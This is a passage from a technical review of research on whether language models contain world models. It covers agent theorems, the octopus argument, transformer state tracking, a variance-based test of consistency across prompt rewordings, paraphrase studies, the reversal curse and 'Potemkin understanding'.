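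The bound assumes a world with fixed rules and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must see the whole state and never act at random. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model's average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. Nayebi proved a similar result for average regret, and it also holds for agents that act at random.

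Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite goals already does half as well as the best agent, and its choices give no information about the world. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. This limits what the theorem implies for language models, because in much of their training they are judged only on the text they produce.

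A chat model that receives a goal and works towards it with software tools is closer to the agents in these theorems than a model that only continues text. For such a model, researchers can test the premises by measuring its performance in a particular domain. Even if the premises hold, the conclusion concerns only the model's choices. A lookup table with a near-optimal action for every history and goal would satisfy the premises, and we could extract accurate transition probabilities from it. The table would contain a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, but would not meet the stricter conditions on internal representations. Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

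### Whether form can be enough

The argument about form and meaning in the "stochastic parrots" paper comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate, so a model cannot learn meaning just by training on more text.

They illustrate this with a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which replies tend to follow which messages, until it can pass for one of the islanders. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks, and Bender and Koller say it could not give useful advice.

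One reply is that patterns among forms can reveal a lot about what the forms describe. Millière and Buckner trace this idea to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in the 1950s that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in. They cite Word2Vec, a program that used this principle to turn words into vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

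The corridor example shows the limits of this reply. From enough records, a learner can work out that there are five positions in a row and that L and R undo each other, but not that L means left. If L moved the counter right and R moved it left, the walks from square 3 would produce the same records. Bender and Koller are right that the records don't determine what the letters refer to. But as with the tic-tac-toe grid, a system could represent the whole layout without knowing this, and most definitions of a world model require only that.

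The octopus example also contains a prediction about behaviour, which is harder to defend. The octopus has read only the messages of two people, while developers train language models on millions of descriptions of bears, sticks and emergencies. They also train many current systems on more than linguistic form, using images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller allow that such data could teach a system something about meaning.

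### Shortcuts and limits on tracking state

Other results concern what a transformer can compute. The obvious way to track a state is to update it once per symbol, so a thousand symbols take a thousand steps in a row. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it cannot use this method on long prompts. It may still be able to track the state in another way.

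Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that this is wrong. We can treat each move as a table that lists where it takes the counter from every square. Two neighbouring tables combine into one table for both moves, and pairs of those combine in turn. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 moves, and twenty for about a million. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton in this way, with the number of layers growing only as the logarithm of the sequence's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length. In the original corridor, for example, the network can compare the number of Rs with the number of Ls.

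Unlike surface patterns, these shortcuts give the correct state. A model that uses one may still satisfy a definition based on representing the state, but it does not simulate the walk move by move. Correct answers therefore do not show that a model works through events in order. Learned shortcuts can also be fragile. Liu and colleagues found that trained transformers often failed on strings that were longer than those in training or had a different mix of symbols.

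If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no shortcut lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision keep track of five shuffled cups for sequences of every length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill et al., 2024) explains this limit and proves that it also holds for common state-space models, an alternative design that seems to carry a state from token to token. The limit also applies to following a chess game in some notations and keeping track of characters in a long story. It is consistent with the result of Liu and colleagues, because their construction adds layers as the sequence gets longer. The limit matters only when the sequence is too long for the layers available, and the proof does not give that length for any particular commercial model.

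With step-by-step reasoning, the model can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, so it only has to read the last order and apply one more shuffle. The network also runs again for each new token, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the answer. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore follow any finite automaton for as long as it has room to write. The state is then in the text as well as in the activations, and later steps depend on it. But mistakes can accumulate. If each step is correct 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is about 37 percent.

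### From theorems to trained models

These results about automata show what a network could do with some setting of its parameters, but training may produce a different setting. The results in favour of world models establish what a perfect predictor or a very general agent must have learned, but a trained model may be neither. For ordinary text, we cannot say how close to perfect a model is. Its penalty per token is easy to measure, but nobody knows the lowest penalty any predictor could achieve, because nobody knows the full process that produced the text.

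Researchers can also use the theorem about goals to predict failures. If the transition probabilities recovered from an agent's choices are far from the true ones, the agent must do badly at some goals in any domain that fits the premises, including goals nobody has thought to test. Researchers don't need access to the agent's activations for this, but they do need to know the true rules of the domain.

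## Consistency across rewordings: the variance test

For most questions people ask a language model, nobody has a set of true rules to check the answers against. Researchers can still apply Kunievsky and Evans's definition, which concerns only how answers vary with wording and intent. Kunievsky and Evans, both at the University of Chicago, turned that definition into a statistical test. They presented it in 2025 as a test for world models, then revised it in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2026), with a larger experiment and a new name for what it measures.

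"Intent comprehension" means recognising what the user wants to know or have done, however the user words it. Kunievsky and Evans still connect this with world models. A robot infers the state of its surroundings from its sensor readings, and they argue that for a language model, the prompt corresponds to the sensor readings and the user's intent to the state. Because the test concerns the user's intent, it is narrower than most of the definitions above, so the corridor model with an outdated layout could pass it.

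### The strict definition and the sufficient one

Let τ(p) be the true intent behind a prompt p, and let π(· | p) be the distribution of the model's responses to p, meaning how likely each possible response is. The definition given earlier is the strict one. In symbols, it requires for every pair of prompts p and q:

- if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(· | p) = π(· | q)
- if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q)

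No real model is likely to pass. It would have to reply "Paris" exactly as often to "What's the capital of France?" as to "Which city is France's capital?", and the same would have to be true of the reply "The capital is Paris."

Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a weaker definition, which they call "sufficient". An evaluator, who may be a person or a program, decides which prompts have the same intent and gives each response a value, so that "three" and "3" can count as the same answer. The two conditions then apply to the distributions of these values. In the 2026 version, distributions for the same intent may differ by up to a tolerance ε, and distributions for different intents must differ by more than ε. Whether a model passes now depends on the evaluator. A model might be consistent for someone who reads travel times to the nearest day but not for someone who reads them to the minute.

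Their account of intent causes a deeper problem. They describe intent as "what the user wants the model to say", and add that two prompts have the same intent if the model reliably gives the same distribution of outputs for both. In their example, one prompt asks whether a fair coin will land heads, and the other whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive. Both prompts ask for a 1 or a 0, and the model should give each answer half the time, so the prompts share an intent.

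Taken literally, this rule makes the test impossible to fail. If a model answers two wordings differently, the rule implies that they had different intents and that the model was right to distinguish them. The definition is meaningful only if someone other than the model decides which prompts share an intent. The coin example also shows how much the test differs from most other definitions of a world model. A system that represented a coin toss and a number line would distinguish them, because they are different situations, but this test treats them as the same.

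### Splitting the variance

Comparing whole distributions for every pair of prompts would take a huge number of answers. Kunievsky and Evans simplify the task by asking questions with numerical answers and analysing the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Let v be the number in an answer, I the intent and p the prompt. Then

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

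Here E[v | I] is the mean answer for one intent, over all its wordings, and E[v | p] is the mean answer to one prompt. The first term is purpose sensitivity (PS), which the 2026 version calls intent sensitivity. It is large if the mean answer varies a lot between intents. The second term, articulation sensitivity (AS), is large if the mean answer varies when only the wording changes. The third, model uncertainty (MU), is the spread of repeated answers to the same prompt. It combines sampling randomness, gaps in the model's knowledge and the openness of the question.

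Dividing each term by the total gives three shares that add up to one. Kunievsky and Evans also write the shares in terms of R², the proportion of variance that a factor explains, but as printed, the second and third expressions already add up to one without the first, so the variance form is the one to use.

Suppose there are two intents with two wordings each, and repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 4. The mean answers are 9 and 11 for the first intent's wordings, and 19 and 21 for the second's. The intents then have means of 10 and 20, each 5 away from the overall mean of 15, so PS is 25. Each wording's mean is 1 away from its intent's mean, so AS is 1. MU is the variance of repeated answers, which is 4, so the total is 30.

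Kunievsky and Evans compare the effects of intent and wording directly using the Meaningful Variability Share, PS / (PS + AS), which here is 25/26, or 0.96. The table shows the results if the second intent's means are 11 and 13 instead, and if the original means stay the same but repeated answers vary less.

| Mean answers to the four prompts | PS | AS | MU | Shares of the total | Meaningful Variability Share |
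|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 11 and 19, 21 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 0.83, 0.03, 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 9, 11 and 11, 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 9, 11 and 19, 21, with less random answers | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.96 |

Changing the wording moves the answers exactly as far in the second row as in the first. The share due to wording is nevertheless five times as large, and the Meaningful Variability Share falls by almost half, only because the answers for the two intents are closer together. The formula gives the same result whether they are closer because the model fails to distinguish the intents or because the correct answers really are close.

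The third row resembles the effect of lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The Meaningful Variability Share does not count this randomness, so a model that answers almost at random could still score well on it. The 2026 version therefore adds an Intent Comprehension Index, the harmonic mean of the Meaningful Variability Share and the PS share. The index is 0.89 in the first row and 0.25 in the second.

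### Prednisone and Sydney

The 2025 experiment had 15 tasks. Kunievsky and Evans put three different values into each question and counted each value as a separate intent. They produced 50 wordings of each question by back-translation, translating it into other languages and back into English. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check whether each wording kept the original meaning. Five open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 7,500 answers per task from each model.

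On a question about a supply of prednisone, a steroid drug, the largest model's shares were 0.947 for purpose, 0.006 for articulation and 0.048 for model uncertainty. On a question about travelling to Sydney, its shares were 0.001, 0.092 and 0.907. The Meaningful Variability Share is 0.99 for prednisone and 0.01 for Sydney, so the model seems to have understood the prednisone question almost perfectly and the Sydney question hardly at all.

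The values in the questions suggest another explanation. The prednisone supplies were 1,000, 7,500 and 10,000 milligrams, so the largest was ten times the smallest. The trips to Sydney started in Boston, New York or Paris, which are all roughly 16,000 to 17,000 kilometres away. A model that represented these distances accurately should give nearly the same travel time for all three.

Suppose a model's mean answers were 21, 21 and 22 hours, wording had no effect, and repeated answers had a standard deviation of three hours. PS would be 0.22 and MU would be 9, so the purpose share would be only about 0.02. If we replaced Paris with Auckland, which is about three hours from Sydney, the purpose share would rise to 0.89, even though the model's knowledge would be the same. The low purpose sensitivity for Sydney is therefore not evidence of an error.

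The articulation share of 0.092 is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on how far apart the cities are. It means changing the wording typically moved the mean answer by about 0.3 of the overall standard deviation. The shift could be a real inconsistency or the result of faults in the translated questions or in how the numbers were read from the answers.

Some of the 2025 figures show such faults. In a task about weight change, the 12-billion-parameter model's answers had a variance of 3.02 × 10⁷ square kilograms, or a standard deviation of about 5,500 kilograms. Sensible answers could not vary that much, so some numbers were probably misread. In a task about Miami, the prompt leaves out units of time, so "1 day" and "24 hours" could enter the calculation as 1 and 24.

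A few such mistakes can dominate the variance. Suppose the answers cluster around 10 hours with a variance of 4, but one in a hundred is given in minutes, as 600. The variance rises to about 3,450. In the 2026 version, Kunievsky and Evans removed answers more than three standard deviations from the mean for their intent, which would exclude the 600s in this example.

### The larger experiment

For the 2026 version, GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, wrote 24 questions in each of five areas: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. One question was how many kilocalories an adult uses in an hour of a given activity, with 12 activities ranging from running to reading. Kunievsky and Evans used ten wordings of each question and collected 25 answers to each prompt from each model, about 1.77 million answers in all. They tested three models from Meta's Llama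 3 family, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 12 and 27 billion.

Changes of intent explained about 20 percent of the variation in answers from the two small Llama models and about 50 percent in answers from the three larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did little better than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The largest Llama had the highest purpose sensitivity in transport and health, and the larger Gemma had the highest in the other three areas.

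When Kunievsky and Evans asked how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour, the smallest Llama's answers for mornings, evenings, weekends and other times overlapped almost completely. Intent accounted for 0.03 of the variance, wording for 0.04 and model uncertainty for 0.93. On a question about average waiting times, the largest Llama's answers differed much more clearly between buses, parcels, medical appointments and other cases. There the shares were 0.76 for intent, 0.14 for wording and 0.09 for model uncertainty.

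The opposite problem appeared in a question about how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends on event coordination. Some wordings led to answers of around 40 hours, others to 60 to 80, and others mostly to more than 100. Wording accounted for 0.69 of the variance on this task and intent for 0.16.

The larger models also had higher articulation shares than the small ones. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that some larger models are more sensitive to the text of the prompt, which makes them respond more to the intent but also to irrelevant wording. They see this as a sign of overfitting, in which models learn accidental patterns in their training data.

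Two other explanations are possible. One is that the articulation share is a fraction of the total variance, and the small models' answers varied more overall. If a small model has a total variance of 100 and an articulation share of 0.05, its raw AS is 5. A larger model with a total of 20 and a share of 0.20 has a raw AS of 4, so rewording affects it less despite its higher share. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a different measure of sensitivity and reports that sensitivity falls steadily with size within each model family. This is consistent with larger models having higher shares partly because their total variance is smaller.

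The other explanation is that some of the rewordings changed the meaning slightly. Kunievsky and Evans accept that this may have happened, but argue that it cannot explain differences between models, because all five received the same prompts. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model that is better at detecting small changes in meaning would respond more strongly to them, and the test would count that response as articulation sensitivity.

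### Whether the prompts were equivalent

The test therefore depends on checking that the rewordings are equivalent, and most of this checking was automatic. GPT-4.1 translated each question through two other languages, at least one of them Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and back into English. It also checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. From 500 candidates per question, a program then selected the ten that differed most from one another.

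That last step avoids near-duplicates, which would make a model look more consistent than it is. But a paraphrase that has drifted in meaning also tends to differ from the rest, so the selection may favour the mistakes that the judge missed. Two people checked 200 of the paraphrases. One accepted 95 percent and the other 91 percent. Together they rejected 25 different paraphrases, but only three were rejected by both. An error rate of a few percent is good enough for most purposes, but it matters when the effect of wording is itself small. One checker also judged 6 percent of the extracted numbers to be wrong, and the other 9 percent.

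*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets stricter conditions for a similar analysis. All versions of a prompt must have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The Miami question in the 2025 experiment seems to fail the answer-format condition because it allows answers in different units.

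The same work includes interactions between items and prompts in its calculation. These interactions could distinguish a wording that raises every answer by five from one that raises some answers and lowers others, but Kunievsky and Evans count both effects as articulation sensitivity. The difference matters for a world model because only the first wording preserves the relations between the answers.

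Even equivalent paraphrases may not resemble what people type. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) finds that the wording of real requests for advice varies along a few stable dimensions, including how specific they are. It recommends that tests cover these dimensions instead of relying on random paraphrases. Back-translating a complete question mostly produces other complete questions, while real users often leave things out. But a vague request gives the model less information, so a different answer may be right. Including such requests would make the test more realistic, but it would be harder to say which prompts are equivalent.

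### What the calculation misses

The definition compares distributions, but the variance test compares only their means. Suppose one wording always gets the answer 10, and another gets 0 half the time and 20 the other half. Both means are 10, so articulation sensitivity is zero, although the model is inconsistent across the two wordings. The spread in answers to the second wording is counted as model uncertainty instead. Low articulation sensitivity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for meeting Kunievsky and Evans's definition. They acknowledge that they use only means and variances, and consider this a reasonable compromise.

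Purpose sensitivity has a similar weakness, because it can be high even if a model confuses most of the intents. One of the 2026 questions asked for annual American production of 12 goods, including corn, coal, rice and cotton. The US produces hundreds of millions of tonnes each of corn and coal, but only a few million each of rice and cotton. A model that got corn and coal roughly right would have a high PS even if its answers for rice and cotton were random. Analysing the logarithms of the answers would give rice and cotton more weight, but the result would then depend on the evaluator's choice of scale.

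The mean of a few answers is noisy, and this noise can be mistaken for an effect of wording. If repeated answers have a variance of 4 and we collect five per prompt, noise adds about 4/5 = 0.8 to the apparent AS when there are many wordings, which is nearly as much as the true value of 1 in the example above. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with a statistical model. The correction seems to work, since the average purpose share was 0.387 with five answers per prompt and 0.385 with 25.

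The average articulation share is less certain, because it was 0.157 in this check but 0.266 in another, even though both assumed normally distributed answers. The ranking of models could still be right, but the absolute figures deserve little weight.

### Answers that are not numbers

A decision such as "approve" or "reject" has no mean, so Kunievsky and Evans replace the variance with entropy, H, the measure in Conant and Ashby's theorem. The decomposition becomes

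H(v) = MI(v; I) + MI(v; p | I) + H(v | p, I)

MI stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The first term is the information the intent gives about the answer. The second is the extra information the wording gives once we know the intent, and the third is the uncertainty that remains.

Suppose a bank asks a model about two loan applicants, using two equivalent sets of instructions. The model approves the first applicant under both sets and the second under only one. It always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Three quarters of the decisions are approvals, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. If we know the applicant, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain on average, all of it due to the wording. The share of the entropy is therefore 0.38 for intent (the applicant), 0.62 for articulation (the wording) and zero for model uncertainty.

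This version solves the problem with means, because the articulation term is zero only if equivalent prompts lead to the same distribution of answers. But it treats all differences between labels as equal. On a five-point scale of credit risk, a model that moves between 3 and 4 has the same entropy as one that moves between 1 and 5. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for how close answers are in meaning, and uses it to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from wording.

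Kunievsky and Evans tried the entropy version on loan approvals and risk ratings, with 12 invented applicants and ten wordings for each task. The two Gemma models based their decisions mostly on the applicant, while the small Llama models often gave different answers to the same prompt. The largest Llama's decisions also depended strongly on the applicant, but some wordings made them systematically more or less favourable to the same person.

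### Tests of newer models

Kunievsky and Evans tested five models, all much older and smaller than the strongest systems now in use, and left models trained for step-by-step reasoning to future work. Later studies include newer models but use related measures rather than the same decomposition.

The closest in form is *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which tests models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measures how much a model's answers to a question vary over ten repeated runs and over 30 versions of the prompt with different tones and personas. It compares both with a "signal", which here is the difference between models on the same question. This can show whether an apparent difference between two models is larger than the noise, but not whether either model responds to a change of intent.

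Other studies record only whether each answer is right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual questions and mathematics problems. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, even though many individual results changed, some for the better and some for the worse. On a set of short factual questions, for example, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 9.1 percent with the original wordings and 6.8 percent when each question was scored by the most common result across all its wordings. These two results differed for 22 percent of the questions.

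On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored three to six points lower on average on the paraphrases than on the original problems. The originals may have been in the models' training data. Faulty paraphrases may also have lowered the scores, since human checkers disagreed with the automatic judgement of equivalence for 2 to 8 percent of the pairs.

A later paper, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of wording from the randomness of sampling. Four models answered each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to the same question were more often split between right and wrong when the wordings differed than when they were the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B, a small model from the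 Chinese company Alibaba, gave split answers 17.2 percent of the time across different wordings and 6.6 percent of the time within the same wording.

We can convert these rates into Kunievsky and Evans's terms. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2 × MU, and two answers to different wordings differ with probability 2 × (AS + MU). For Qwen-3 8B, MU is then 0.033 and AS is 0.053, so wording accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in correctness within a question.

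The third term, PS, applies less well when v is correctness, because it then measures how much the model's success rate differs from question to question, which depends on how hard the questions are. A perfect model would have a PS of zero. Kunievsky and Evans point out that the decomposition is uninformative when a model is always right, since there is no variance to explain.

Models with the same average accuracy can also differ greatly in consistency. Suppose two models are each right 50 percent of the time, but one answers half of the questions correctly in every wording, while the other answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. If we ask a random question in five random wordings, the first model gets all five right half the time and the second only about 3 percent of the time. Faghih and colleagues found smaller differences of this kind among real models. On a test of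 using software tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had almost the same average accuracy. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 percentage points more likely to succeed with all five wordings, but 6.8 points less likely to succeed with at least one.

They also compared Qwen-3 models with and without their reasoning mode on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Reasoning lowered accuracy by only three points on average, but the share of questions the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. The models became more reliable on 25 percent of the questions and less reliable on 32 percent. At least in this model family, writing out intermediate steps did not make the answers less dependent on wording.

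## Whether consistent answers show understanding

Researchers can measure consistency far more easily than understanding, but treating it as a sign of understanding could mislead them. A system might answer every wording of a question the same way without having a world model. It might also have a good world model and still have reason to answer two wordings differently.

### A consistent system that models nothing

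A program could answer questions about the distances between towns in two steps. It would first rewrite each question in a standard form, so that "How far is Arden from Brill?" and "What's the distance between Arden and Brill?" both become DISTANCE(Arden, Brill). It would then look this up in a table and print the stored number. The program would get a perfect result on the variance test, because intent would explain all of the variation in its answers and wording would explain none. It would do just as well if the table were filled with random numbers, and nothing in it represents where the towns are.

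A defender of the test could rightly reply that the rewriting part is impressive, but recognising that two questions are equivalent mostly takes knowledge of language. It takes knowledge of the towns only when the equivalence depends on facts about them. For example, to match "the distance from the county's only port to Brill" with the same entry, the program would need the information that Arden is the port.

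The philosopher Gottlob Frege observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, so a competent speaker may not know that they refer to the same planet. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) bases a test of GPT-3.5 on this idea. The model itself paraphrased each question in English and translated it into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, which makes it harder to blame inconsistent answers on a failure to recognize that the wordings are equivalent. Ohmer and colleagues also asked each English question twice in the same words to measure how much the answers varied by chance.

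On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, two runs with the same wording agreed 88.9 percent of the time, but answers to a question and its paraphrase agreed only 61.5 percent of the time. When asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, GPT-3.5 named Brigitte Oertli in response to one wording and Karin Dedler in response to the other. It was also almost four percentage points more accurate about Dutch writers when asked in Dutch than on average across the languages tested.

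Some of the inconsistency did not concern facts. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Translating only the sentences into German left 88.5 percent of the answers unchanged, while translating only the instructions left 57.9 percent unchanged. The model seems to have understood the sentences about equally well in both languages but interpreted the task differently when the instructions were in German. A low consistency score therefore does not always mean that a model lacks knowledge of the subject.

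GPT-3.5 was also more consistent when its original answer was right than when it was wrong, by more than chance variation could explain. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that the model had learned some correct answers separately in each language, since the truth appears in texts in all of them. A model is much less likely to learn the same unusual mistake separately in two languages. If a question has ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent errors will match only one time in ten. Shared mistakes are therefore better evidence of a shared source than shared correct answers are, except for popular misconceptions, which also appear in many languages.

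### Different questions that rest on one fact

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for such shared mistakes in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's exact phrasing or language, but that its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information. They concluded that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single universal world model.

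The town program shows why the second comparison is harder to pass. Suppose its table lists straight-line distances of 30 kilometres from Arden to Brill, 40 from Brill to Corley, and 90 from Arden to Corley. The program will give the same figures however the questions are worded, but no map fits all three, because the first two mean that Arden and Corley can be at most 70 kilometres apart. We can see this without knowing the true distances. A program that worked out its answers from a map could not make this kind of mistake. If its map showed Arden too far west, many of its distances would be wrong, but they would all fit that one wrong position.

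A table of separately stored answers can be consistent if its author fills it in carefully. For 100 towns, the table would need 4,950 distances, plus 485,100 entries for questions such as "Is Brill or Corley closer to Arden?" With a map, all of these answers can be calculated from 200 coordinates, two per town. Consistency across many kinds of question therefore does not prove that a language model has a world model, but each new kind it answers consistently makes it less plausible that the answers are stored separately.

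GPT-4o may have had world models even though it failed to meet this higher standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) argues that people have several world models, each internally consistent, that may not agree with one another. A Londoner who uses the Underground diagram on the train and a street map on foot might give incompatible answers about how far apart two stations are. Wolfram and Schein's result is evidence against a single world model behind every answer, but it is compatible with the local world models that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect to find in general-purpose systems.

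### The reversal curse

The simplest way to ask two questions about one fact is to ask for it in opposite directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." For the 30 facts written with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1 percent of the time.

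The researchers also trained the model on facts about invented people that put the name before the description. When they then gave the model a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. This happened even though the training data included facts about other invented people in both orders.

A similar gap appeared for real people. When asked to name a celebrity's mother or father, GPT-4 answered correctly 79 percent of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name the child of each parent in these pairs, it answered correctly only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Training to protect people's privacy may have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same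 pattern.

GPT-4 readily infers "B is A" when the prompt itself contains "A is B", so the failure lies in retrieving facts learned in training, not in logic. Larger training sets do not remove the problem, according to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Most things are mentioned only rarely, even in a large training set, so many facts appear in just one order. Their remedy was to train on each text both forwards and backwards, with names and other chosen phrases left intact.

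Other remedies hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what two of these methods change inside a model. On facts about fictional celebrities, the methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4 percent in a version of BERT and 45.0 percent in a small Gemma model. But accuracy fell to zero when training never required the model to fill in the name that the reversed question asks for.

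The activations for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart. In the Gemma model, a linear classifier given the difference between two activations could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models stored each fact twice, once for each direction, though they could not rule out a more complicated link between the entries. If they are right, these models, like the lookup program, answer both questions correctly by using a separate entry for each.

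### Defining a concept and applying it

A definition of a concept and an example of it should also rest on the same knowledge. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40 percent of the time when asked to edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example, about 27 percent of their answers were wrong, where guessing would give 50 percent. (The published rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.)

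In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built. They argue that a few exam questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a model can define a haiku and still fail to write one, exams designed for people are not valid tests of its understanding.

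This argument depends on people not failing in the same way, and there is little evidence for that. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples of the models' errors that people who understood the concepts would not make them. Yet Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite earlier work in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said 798 was "less even" than 400.

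In a further test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified what it had written. On a scale where 0 means no disagreement and 1 means random answers, GPT-4o scored 0.64, OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 0.04. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, tied for the worst result among the seven models. GPT-4o's errors look more like conflicting versions of a concept, and DeepSeek-R1's more like a stable misunderstanding, but the two tests used different examples, so this comparison is not conclusive.

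### When a change of wording should change the answer

Wording is often evidence about the person asking, so a change of wording can change the correct answer, unlike the changes considered so far. Suppose a user writes, "When is Mother's Day? I need to organise something." The date is in May in the United States and usually in March in Britain. If 20 percent of users are British and the rest are American, and 90 percent of the British users but only 1 percent of the Americans write "organise" with an s, the chance that this user is British is 0.18 / 0.188, or about 96 percent. A model that changes its answer because of that spelling is using information about the world.

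Kunievsky and Evans recognise that style is correlated with facts about the writer, but treat the correlation as something a good model should filter out. Whether it should depends on the question. Sensitivity to wording is justified if the right answer depends on something that the wording is evidence for. We can check this by stating the missing fact outright. If both users add that they live in Ohio, the spelling has nothing more to contribute, and the answers should be the same:

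P(answer | wording, country) = P(answer | country)

Facts about the user don't affect who won a medal in 1988 or whether a box balances on a ball. Wording doesn't affect whether the box balances either, so the reversed answer that Yildirim and Paul found when they changed "ball" and "box" to "sphere" and "cube" was unjustified.

If careless questions tend to get careless answers in the training text, a language model that predicts text well should give a worse answer when a question is full of typing errors. Inconsistent answers can therefore come from an accurate model of how people write as well as from a poor model of the subject.

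Details that should not matter also affect people's answers. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. When a pot of soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, people correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns the stove on, it should get colder, but people often still choose "warmer", and so do the models. People answered 64 percent of questions about compass directions correctly when the questions mentioned a distant city, and 58 percent when they mentioned a painting.

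Overall, the human participants were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Carelessness does not explain all of the human errors. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and even to justify them.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They acknowledge that people may instead have abstract knowledge but not always apply it. Either way, consistency is too strict a requirement if we want to say that people have world models of stoves and soup. The human errors fit better with Yildirim and Paul's view that worldly knowledge comes in degrees.

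### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

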